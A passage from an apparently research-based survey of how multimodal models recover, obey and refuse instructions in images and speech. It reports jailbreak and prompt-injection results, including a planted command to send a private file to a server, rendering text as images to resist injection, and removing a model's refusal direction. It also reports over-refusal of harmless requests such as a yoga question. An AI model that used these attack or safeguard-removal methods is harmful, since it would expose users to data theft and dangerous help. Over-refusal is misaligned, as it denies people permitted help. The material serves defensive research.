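If y is the animal's scientific name, the saved vector specified the task, because nothing else in the second run did. Without the patch, accuracy was 0.01 or lower, and always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 0.14. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

| Model | Typed examples in the prompt | Task vector from typed examples |
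|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

A single task vector worked better than the full typed examples it came from. With the examples in the prompt, the models often described the photograph or repeated the input instead of doing the task. The examples came before the photograph, so the model had already computed the task vector by then, but it often failed to apply the vector. The task vector also worked better than examples given as photographs, which scored 0.43 on Idefics2.

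Luo and colleagues also examined the hidden state at each layer of Idefics2 using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state to show which words would be most likely at that point. Over roughly the first half of the layers, the state reflected only the separator. Over the next 40%, the most likely words summarised the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals or "species" for scientific names. In the last 10%, the most likely word was the answer. The phases were much the same for typed examples and photographs.

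Typed instructions also produced task vectors. In Idefics2, these worked about as well as vectors from five examples, and averaging the two kinds worked better still. These vectors could also override a different task in the prompt. When the two tasks were conflicting format requests, such as answering in capitals or in quotation marks, patching got the model to attempt the new one 59% of the time, compared with 49% when the same instruction was put in the system prompt. These format requests are the closest the tests come to an instruction like "answer only in French".

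Much of this mechanism seems to form in the language model before it is trained on images. The researchers gave the same typed examples to LLaVA-1.5 and to Vicuna, the language model it was built from, and compared the two task vectors by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.95 for this pair and 0.89 for Idefics2 and its language model, Mistral, while mismatched pairs averaged 0.58. A task vector from the text-only model also worked when patched into its vision-language counterpart to set the task for an image, with accuracies of 0.37 and 0.52.

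These results are limited because the models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the main tasks have short factual answers. The instructions were always typed, never shown in an image. Patching also inserts the task vector directly, so it shows what the model does once it has that state, but not that a sign in a photograph would produce the state, let alone that the model would obey the sign.

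Research on newer models supports the idea of shared representations. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extracted similar vectors from Qwen3-VL for relations such as "above" and "right of". In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), researchers derived a vector for each emotion from text alone and added it at Qwen3-VL's image positions. The text vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with vectors derived from photographs of faces, yet they pushed the model towards the chosen emotion almost as strongly as the photograph vectors did. The same was true of InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3.

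Other evidence suggests that the mechanism is not fully shared. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often use different circuits for the same task in different modalities, although it also reports steering vectors that work in both directions between text and images. Most likely, separate circuits lead to a partly shared summary of the task.

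### Legibility and attack success

A model can follow an instruction in an image or a recording only if it can make out the words. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how much this matters for harmful requests in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They rendered 1,000 adversarial prompts as black text on a white background, in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and asked four models to follow the instructions in the image. They call this prompt injection, but a harmful request from the user is a jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates for some of the font sizes and for the same prompts entered as text.

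| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Success rose steeply as the text grew to about 10 pixels, then levelled off. In the three-step formula, the smallest text lowers the chance that the model recovers the instruction, which accidentally protects the model. Legibility can't explain why GPT-4o complied with over a third of the typed prompts but at most 7.7% of the drawn ones, because its rate for drawn prompts had already levelled off as the text got larger.

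Balakrishnan and colleagues then asked whether success could be predicted from the distance between the embedding of an image and the embedding of the text it contains. They scaled both vectors to length 1 and measured

d = ‖v_image − v_text‖

Larger text gave smaller embedding distances, and attacks succeeded more often when the distance was smaller. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the target model and on whether JinaCLIP or Qwen3-VL-Embedding produced the embeddings.

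These correlations are strong, but they don't show that alignment inside the target model causes attacks to succeed. The distances come from separate embedding models, so they don't measure the hidden states of GPT-4o or Claude. Each correlation also uses only twelve averages, and much of its strength comes from the smallest fonts. For the ten font sizes from 10 pixels up, the published averages with JinaCLIP give correlations of about −0.6 for Qwen3-VL, −0.1 for Mistral, +0.2 for GPT-4o and +0.8 for Claude. Once the text is readable, a smaller distance no longer reliably predicts more success, which suggests that the distance mainly measures legibility.

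The results for damaged images fit that reading. Heavy blur increased the JinaCLIP distance by 12% and cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% against Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% against Mistral. But rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rates for both models and left GPT-4o's unchanged, so legibility depends on the model. The study used one plain style of text and one set of prompts, and its judge counted a response as a success if it gave any relevant information, even with a warning.

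### Where speech and text converge

Some speech models turn a spoken instruction into something close to text. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models that take in and produce speech tokens. The models were trained partly on sentences that switch between speech and text, but were not trained to transcribe. The researchers applied the logit lens at each speech position. In a model built on Llama 3.2-3B, the early layers favoured speech tokens, the middle layers favoured text tokens, and the last few returned to speech. For 72% of words in natural recordings, the written form of the word being spoken was among the ten most likely tokens at some layer. When a speaker asked for the capital of the United Kingdom, "London" also appeared, although the speaker had not said it.

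This hidden transcription depended on how the model was trained. The researchers trained their own versions and repeated the test on short synthesised prompts. One version started from a text model, and a third of its training data mixed speech and text within sentences. It recovered 49% of the words. Recovery was 4% without the mixed sentences and 2% for a model that started from random weights. It also fell to 3% when mixed sentences made up five-sixths of the data.

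Most voice assistants with attached encoders answer in text, and speech and text converge less completely in these models. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same questions typed and spoken. It compared their hidden states using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the internal arrangements of two sets of vectors are. Speech and text became similar in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, but the similarity was weak in the older Qwen2-Audio.

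Even in the two models with strong alignment, the answers to typed and spoken questions diverged in the late layers. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni got 72.7% right when the problems were typed and 59.9% when they were spoken. Most of the gap came from problems that require following a chain of claims about who is lying, where the model got 89.6% right typed and 52.0% spoken. On general knowledge questions, the gap was only about three points. A short command like "answer only in French" needs little reasoning, so speaking it instead of typing it should make less difference, though Hsu and colleagues didn't test commands.

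Other studies disagree about whether speech and text representations become more similar in deeper layers. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight speech models and found that the cosine similarity between speech and text rose steadily through the layers, while the straight-line distance between them also grew. The vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions but differed more in length. By contrast, *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) found that cosine similarity fell with depth in Phi-4-MM. The studies used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

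Cosine similarity may miss some of the alignment between audio and text. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, compared recordings of, say, an angry voice with sentences such as "The speaker feels angry". Cosine similarity barely distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones, because most of each vector had nothing to do with the emotion. They then compared only the 100 or 200 neurons most specific to each label. Matching pairs shared many more of these neurons than mismatched pairs did.

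Lin and colleagues also tested whether the shared neurons affect the output. They used text alone to work out how the neurons' activity changes from one label to another, then added that change while the model processed a recording. This could make Qwen2.5-Omni report that every silent recording sounded happy. It reported this for 20% of the recordings without the change, and for 45% with the best set of random neurons. Across three models, steering the shared neurons worked better than steering random ones for 42 of 72 labels. The effect was much weaker in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which also receives a written transcript. The labels concern the voice, the language and animal sounds, so the experiment shows that text and audio share concepts but doesn't show that they share instructions.

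*Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) studies something closer to an instruction. Its researchers added a direction for the task "transcribe" to the middle layers of Qwen2-Audio, which then transcribed recordings without being prompted to. On a standard test, the model got 8.35% of the words wrong when they added the direction at both text and audio positions, and 14.90% when they added it only at text positions. As with the patched photographs, the researchers supplied the task themselves, so the result doesn't show that a voice in a recording would have the same effect.

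How far speech and text converge matters for jailbreaks because of the bound that Chen and colleagues derived for omni-models. They assume that a typed request and its spoken version produce nearly the same distribution of hidden states in the middle to late layers. If P_text and P_audio are those distributions and

KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) < δ

then the outputs must also be close. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the difference in the probability of any given reply to √(δ/2), as long as the reply depends on the input only through those hidden states. With δ = 0.02, the difference would be at most 10 percentage points.

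The argument is valid, but middle-layer similarity doesn't establish its premise. CKA ignores shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling, so two sets of hidden states can score 1 while occupying entirely different regions, which would make the KL divergence huge. The late-layer gap that Hsu and colleagues found is a more direct reason for caution, because one model gave different answers to the same words after the representations had aligned. Researchers therefore have to measure on each model whether a spoken jailbreak works as well as a typed one.

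## Why a recovered instruction is obeyed

A model that recovers the words "answer only in French" from a photograph will switch language only if it also treats them as a request. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages, pictures and its own earlier replies as one sequence of vectors. The architecture does not determine which parts are commands, so the model has to infer this.

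Special tokens show where each message begins and ends, and markers around a picture or recording identify the kind of input. Neither these markers nor the visual and audio tokens themselves indicate that the content should be treated only as data. A photographed exam question that the user wants answered gets the same markers as a café sign that the user wants translated, and both usually arrive inside the user's message.

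Models lose track of such boundaries even without an attack. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on a passage to edit, followed on the next line by a casual comment from the user, such as a remark about sleeping badly. Depending on the model, the comment ended up inside the edited passage in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. Adding a blank line didn't help. Explicit markers around the passage significantly lowered the rate in 19 of the models (from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8) but didn't bring it to zero.

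### The instruction hierarchy

Developers try to teach models to prioritise instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a ranking in which the developer's system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank text from third parties such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it, or refuse if it can't proceed. For example, a car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but shouldn't obey a user who tells it to sell a car for $1.

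"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which lower-ranked instructions either fit with higher-ranked ones or conflict with them. In the first kind, a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into pieces placed at different levels, and the model was trained to answer the whole request. In the second, it was trained to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

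All of this training used text, and Wallace and colleagues left images and audio to future work. For comparison, they wrote a system prompt that ranked instructions in images or audio below the user's messages and above text from tools. This ranking depends on an instruction's form instead of its source, so a worksheet the user photographed and a stranger's sign would have the same rank.

Current models don't follow the ranking reliably even in text. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed and changing only how each instruction arrived. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first won in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. A policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of them in OpenAI's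 open gpt-oss models. On tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, the policy won less often in the real system message than in user text labelled as coming from the operator, by 6 to 49 percentage points in every model. The official role of a message was therefore a weaker signal than a plain-text label in these models, though the strongest commercial models may do better.

### Role confusion

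A model could violate the ranking because it misidentifies the source of a command, or because it identifies the source correctly and obeys anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues for the first explanation. Its method uses a model's hidden states to measure which role the model assigns to a piece of text.

They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its reply. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the role from the hidden state at each token. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only what the markers do to the hidden states. For a token t with hidden state h_t, the score for the user role is

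Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

and the other roles have matching scores.

The probe was trained using only markers, but it responded to style. Ye and colleagues wrapped users' messages from 200 real conversations in the markers for tool output. Across four models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, when it should have dropped to about zero if the markers determined the role. The score for tool output never passed 20%. Text that reads like a user's message falls in nearly the same region of hidden-state space as text that the software has labelled as the user's.

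Userness also predicted whether the model would obey. The researchers hid one fixed command, to send a private file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied the framing around the command, sometimes claiming that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The probe reads the hidden states before the model starts its reply.

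On its own, this correlation doesn't show that Userness causes obedience, because a framing that raises Userness could also raise obedience in some other way. The correlation did hold after the researchers controlled for the role each framing claimed. A second experiment, in which the injected text imitated the model's own reasoning, gives better evidence of a cause. Rewriting that text in a different style, with the same argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

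The study covers only text, and the researchers probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The account extends to a sign in a photograph only if the sign's wording pushes hidden states towards the region for user text, either at the visual tokens or at the later positions that draw on them. Userness measured there would also have to predict which signs the model obeys, and changing userness without changing the words would have to change obedience. The shared task vectors that Luo and colleagues found make the first condition plausible, but those vectors represent only the task, not who set it. Speech would need its own tests, because a model could also identify the speaker from the sound of the voice.

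In the text experiments, the markers identified the command as tool output, but its wording suggested that it came from a user. When a user uploads a photograph of a sign, the photograph is inside the user's message, so the markers and the sign's wording both suggest that the command comes from the user. If nothing else mattered, models should obey the sign about as readily as a typed request.

### Turning untrusted text into images

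In practice, models often don't obey the instructions they recover from images or speech. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) explains this by how models learn to follow instructions. Developers teach that skill almost entirely with typed instructions, and train models mainly to describe pictures and transcribe recordings. A model should therefore learn much more firmly to act on typed commands than on drawn or spoken ones.

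They first tested this on six models with 21 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as answering in French and answering in German. When a model received only one instruction, it nearly always complied, whether the instruction was typed or drawn. When it received one typed and one drawn instruction, it followed the typed one more often, from about twice as often in Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 300 times as often in Kimi-K2.6. The order varied, so position alone doesn't explain the preference.

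Zhang and colleagues then used the preference to build Pictionary, a defence against prompt injection. The software around the model converts all untrusted text into an image before the model receives it, and leaves the system prompt and the user's request as text. They tested it on ten models with two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user asks the model to summarise a document and answer three questions, and the document contains a command to call an unrelated tool. In AgentDojo, an agent works on tasks in banking, travel and office software, and the command is in the output of one of its tools. An attack counted as a success if any of seven fixed wordings worked. The last column gives the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed under attack.

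| Model | DirectInject attacks, text → image | AgentDojo attacks, text → image | AgentDojo tasks completed, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 90.4% → 90.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 70.5% → 62.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 92.7% → 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0.0% | 14.6% → 0.0% | 50.3% → 43.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0.0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 71.4% → 64.9% |
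| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% | 88.8% → 90.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 84.7% → 84.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% | 87.1% → 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% | 77.7% → 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 63.8% → 52.0% |

The average attack success rate across the ten models fell from 59% to 23% on DirectInject and from 36% to 16% on AgentDojo, and no model's rate rose. The average share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 78% to 74%, though Grok 4.3 lost 14 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 10.

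The models could read the commands but mostly did not act on them, so poor reading explains little of the fall in successful attacks. On DirectInject, the models still answered questions about the same rendered documents almost as well as before, and most scored above 98%. On AgentDojo, an agent that misread an account number could try to follow the attacker's command but fail to carry it out exactly. Counting such attempts as successes raised the success rates for image attacks by at most 6.2 points.

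Fixed wordings are a weak test, because a real attacker can adapt. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two automated attackers and paid seven experts for a total of 144 hours of attacks. They pooled every attack that anyone had found, including attacks designed for images, and ran the pool against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
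| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

This result is much more mixed. The defence greatly changed Haiku's score but barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which already resisted most attacks in text, it lowered the score by only about two points. Most of the commands that still worked on those two models in text also worked as images.

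How much performance drops when a model receives tool outputs as images depends on whether the task needs exact characters. On multi-turn customer-service tasks, three models lost 0.9 to 2.1 points when every tool output was an image. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real software bugs, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. A code edit has to match the source file exactly, so a single misread character can make it fail. Images also cost more to process than the text they replace, though total cost never more than doubled in the tests.

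Turning the documents into speech similarly reduced DirectInject's attack success rate, from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. This result is preliminary because it covers only two models, but it suggests that the effect isn't specific to pictures.

Zhang and colleagues compared four base models with their tuned versions to test whether instruction tuning causes the preference for text. Tuning raised the success rate of typed attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 2.4% to 69.0%, but drawn attacks rose only from 0.0% to 4.8%. InternVL3.5-1B showed the same pattern. They conclude that the gap is largely absent in base models, but InternVL3.5-38B is an exception. Its base version already followed 50.0% of typed attacks and 2.4% of drawn ones, so most of its gap existed before tuning.

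A second experiment supports the hypothesis more directly. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on harmless instructions drawn as images, with no attacks in the data. The success rate of attacks drawn as images then rose by 13 to 19 points in all three. Models' weak tendency to obey instructions in images therefore depends on how they are currently trained. Developers who train agents to work from screenshots, or assistants to act on speech, may unintentionally make them more likely to obey attacks in those forms.

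Pictionary also has no effect on a command that is already in an image. With the café sign, there was no text for software to convert, so the only part of this protection that applies is the model's tendency not to follow instructions in images.

### Authority and refusal are different factors

These results seem to conflict with a common finding in jailbreak research that a model refuses a harmful request when it is typed but complies when it is in an image. Zhang and colleagues point out that following an instruction and refusing harmful content are separate behaviours, and that both can be weaker for images. They are the second and third factors in the three-step formula. The second, the chance that a model takes recovered words as a request, measures the command's authority.

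Let r, a and s be the changes in the three factors when a command moves from text to an image, each written as the image value divided by the typed value. Then

success as an image ÷ success as text = r × a × s

For a planted command to answer in French, s is about 1, so a loss of authority lowers the success rate directly. For Kimi-K2.6 on DirectInject, the ratio was 7.1 ÷ 80.4, or about 0.09. (Some of the planted commands in these benchmarks, such as retrieving a password, might also prompt a refusal. If refusal is weaker for images, then authority fell by even more than the ratio suggests.)

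With a harmful request, s can be large. If a model refuses 97% of typed requests, 3% get past refusal, and an image could raise that share as much as 33-fold, which could outweigh a big loss of authority. If refusals fail half the time on text, s can't exceed 2, and a modest loss of authority is enough to make the image the weaker attack.

A partial test is possible with Claude Haiku 4.5, because it appears in both kinds of research. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful requests in several ways, each with a text version and an image version. They counted an attack as successful if any of up to five attempts worked.

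| Test on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Planted command, DirectInject | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Planted command, pooled adaptive attacks | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| User's harmful request, in code | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| User's harmful request, as riddles | 39.6% | 13.8% |

The first three rows fit the explanation well. In the same model, images made planted commands much weaker but made the coded harmful request nearly four times as successful. Both versions of the coded request used typed text to tell the model to decode the message and carry it out, so authority should have been about equal. Unless Haiku decoded the picture much better than the text, most of the increase must come from weaker refusal.

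Riddles worked less well as pictures than as text. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the pictures being more ambiguous, and models did misunderstand them more often, so the loss comes from the first factor. The image version did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons they report. Which version did better also depended on the model. Disguising a request by replacing key words worked much better in text on Gemini 3 Flash (58.8% against 32.8%) but much better in images on Gemini 3.1 Pro (48.6% against 19.0%).

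MMJailBench is consistent with part of the explanation. Its conditional success rates, which exclude r, are 42.34% for drawn requests and 50.89% for typed ones, and their ratio puts a × s at about 0.83. Typed requests already got past refusal at least half the time, so s could not have been much above 2. The figures can't separate a from s. Authority may have fallen, or some models may have learned to be stricter about harmful text in pictures, a type of attack that researchers have published since 2023.

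The average attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the benchmark was only 9.0%, so images had plenty of room to weaken its refusals. But the rate differed by just 0.8 points between typed and drawn requests. Either the two effects cancelled out almost exactly or, more likely, neither was large. A model with strong refusals on text is therefore not necessarily weaker on images.

Another part of MMJailBench isolates refusal better. Wang and colleagues tested requests with no picture and with different kinds of picture. Jailbreaks succeeded 34.8% of the time with no picture and between 35.5% and 37.0% with a blank, noisy or nature image. The rate rose to 45.2% with an identity credential and 47.7% with an authorisation document. None of these pictures carried the request, so there is little reason to think they changed whether the model recovered it or took it as a request. The credential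 and the document probably made the request look more legitimate, which made the model less likely to refuse.

The evidence supports treating authority and refusal as separate factors that an image can affect in opposite directions. It doesn't show that images always weaken refusal more than authority. Which effect is larger depends on the model, the disguise and how well refusal works on text.

### When the user tells the model to follow the image

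Much of the difference between the two attacks comes from who controls the typed text. A user who types "do what the image says" gives the image the authority of a typed request. The user may do this for a good reason, such as getting help with a photographed worksheet, or as part of a jailbreak. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) describes attacks in which harmless typed text directs the model to a harmful instruction in a picture. It also reports that training on hierarchy conflicts in text carries over only partly to images.

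In early experiments, Azulay and colleagues found that without an explicit typed instruction to interpret the picture and act on it, models often just described the image or went off topic. Adding that instruction brings a back to about 1, and the outcome then depends mostly on whether the model can read the picture and whether it refuses.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found a mechanism that may help explain why models obey these instructions. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report either the picture or the caption. Some attention heads promoted the answer from whichever source the question named. The experiment tested conflicting information, not commands, but similar heads could direct a model to an instruction in a picture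 when the user refers to that picture.

Someone who plants a sign in a café can't type in the user's message, so their command has only the authority the model gives to pictures. That is why rendering untrusted text as images can reduce prompt injection but does nothing against a user who wants forbidden help. The protection is probably also weaker when an innocent user delegates too broadly. If a user asks an agent to follow the setup steps on a web page and an attacker has added one, the request covers that step too, whether the model receives the page as text or as an image.

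## Why refusal works less well on images

When a user tells a model to follow instructions in a picture, the only protection left is the model's own refusal. Researchers understand refusal much better for typed requests than for pictures, so this section starts with text.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its hidden states at the template tokens after the instruction, just before the reply begins. At each layer and position, they averaged the hidden states for each group and took the difference:

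r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This gave many candidate directions per model, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, then

s = h · r̂

measures how far a hidden state h lies along the refusal direction.

Subtracting the component along the refusal direction r̂ from every hidden state made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

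Anyone with a model's weights can permanently remove the refusal direction. Doing this to Qwen 7B raised the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 7.0% to 79.2%. But removing the direction doesn't always remove refusal. For Llama-2 7B, the rate reached 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one, which contains safety guidelines.

Later research shows that the single refusal direction is a simplification, though still a useful one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises two results from 2025. One group found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026)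 computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

A model could fail to refuse a harmful request in an image for at least three reasons. The image may produce hidden states so different from those produced by the same content in text that the layers responsible for refusal don't respond. The model may not detect the hazard. Or it may detect the hazard but not use that information when it generates its reply.

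### Hidden states that miss the refusal mechanism

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal works less well on images because their hidden states don't match those of equivalent text. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked three vision-language models to describe the toxic content of either the image or the caption. Another model judged the replies, and a reply without toxic content counted as a successful defence.

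| Model | Gun, caption | Gun, image | Alcohol, caption | Alcohol, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.9% | 5.7% | 83.3% | 5.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 51.9% | 2.0% | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.3% | 0.8% | 21.1% | 0.0% |

Qwen-VL-Chat's underlying language model scored 86.4% on the gun captions, so adding vision had not weakened its handling of text.

The test has a serious flaw, because it counts describing a knife or a drink as a failure. A user who uploads a photograph of a kitchen knife or a glass of wine should normally get a description. Qwen-VL-Chat's score of 88.7% on knife captions could equally well measure over-refusal. The figures show that the same content led to very different behaviour in words and in pictures, but they don't measure how often these models give dangerous help.

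To find where refusal starts, Xu and colleagues told the models to apologise if the input was toxic. At each layer j, they applied the logit lens to the last position and compared the result with the layer before:

D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)]

Here P_j(x) is the probability that layer j gives to x as the next token. The researchers took refusal to start at the first layer where an apologetic word such as "sorry" had the largest increase of any token in the vocabulary. As a check, they blocked attention to the toxic words in a few layers at a time. Refusals fell most when they blocked it in the layers they had identified.

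In those layers, the hidden states for an image and its caption had a lower cosine similarity than CLIP's embeddings of the same pair. Adding the caption's average hidden state to the image's positions restored many refusals, especially when done in those layers. Xu and colleagues concluded that image states reach these layers in a form the refusal mechanism can't use.

Neither result quite establishes that. Cosine similarities from two different models aren't on the same scale, so CLIP's score is a poor standard for judging the other model's. Adding the caption's hidden state also gives the model the hazard in text form, so it may be responding to the text rather than using the picture any better.

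Their fix, text-guided alignment, changes how the model learns to process images. At each training step, the model first processes a caption, and the loss then pushes the image's average hidden state at each layer towards the caption's. The loss also penalises the model if the image's state is further from the caption's than the state of a retrieved text on a related subject is. The model trained this way scored 30.8% on gun images, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6 with the same language model. That language model scored 52.5% on gun captions, so the fix closed a little over half of the gap between images and captions, without any safety training on images.

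*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it tested requests for harmful help. It used 972 samples from an existing benchmark, each in a text-only version and a version that combines text with an image. When the request included an image, the refusal rate fell by an average of 31.6 percentage points across four open models, by 26.0 points for GPT-5.4-mini and by 22.1 points for Gemini-3-Flash. Misunderstood requests explain little of this drop, because 83% to 98% of the non-refusals addressed the harmful intent at least partly.

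The researchers then used typed requests to find a refusal boundary in hidden-state space, beyond which a model becomes much more likely to refuse. When they moved the hidden states for image inputs across this boundary, the models refused even harmless requests. Without this change, most harmful image inputs stayed on the side where models comply. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when an image is present, but harmful images usually don't move the hidden states far enough to activate it.

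Their repair fine-tunes the model to move harmful image inputs across the existing boundary, while limiting how far they move and keeping harmless inputs where they were. This raised the average refusal rate on harmful image inputs to 99% and reduced general performance by less than 2%.

The boundary experiment locates the failure more precisely than the caption experiment, but it doesn't identify the cause. The hidden states would end up on the wrong side of the boundary whether the model never detected the hazard or detected it and then lost that information.

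### What a blank image does

An image can also change refusals when it shows nothing harmful. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, some of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 22 settings in all.

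Using both sets of requests let them separate two things that a refusal rate combines. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. If z converts a share to the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones better. The threshold c measures how readily the model refuses overall, and a lower c means more refusals. In the table, a positive shift means the blank image made the model stricter.

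| Model | Shift | Harmful requests refused, text → blank image | Harmless requests refused, text → blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | +0.73 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean told harmful requests from harmless ones just as well with the blank image as without it (d′ was about 1.1 either way), but with the image it refused far fewer of both. Across all 22 settings, the blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven.

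Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank picture, while neutral text of the same length mostly didn't. In most settings the image came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so a later image can't change the hidden states for the request itself, yet refusals still changed. In four of five models, the change disappeared or shrank when the researchers stopped later positions from attending to the image. The image therefore affects the decision to refuse after the model has processed the request.

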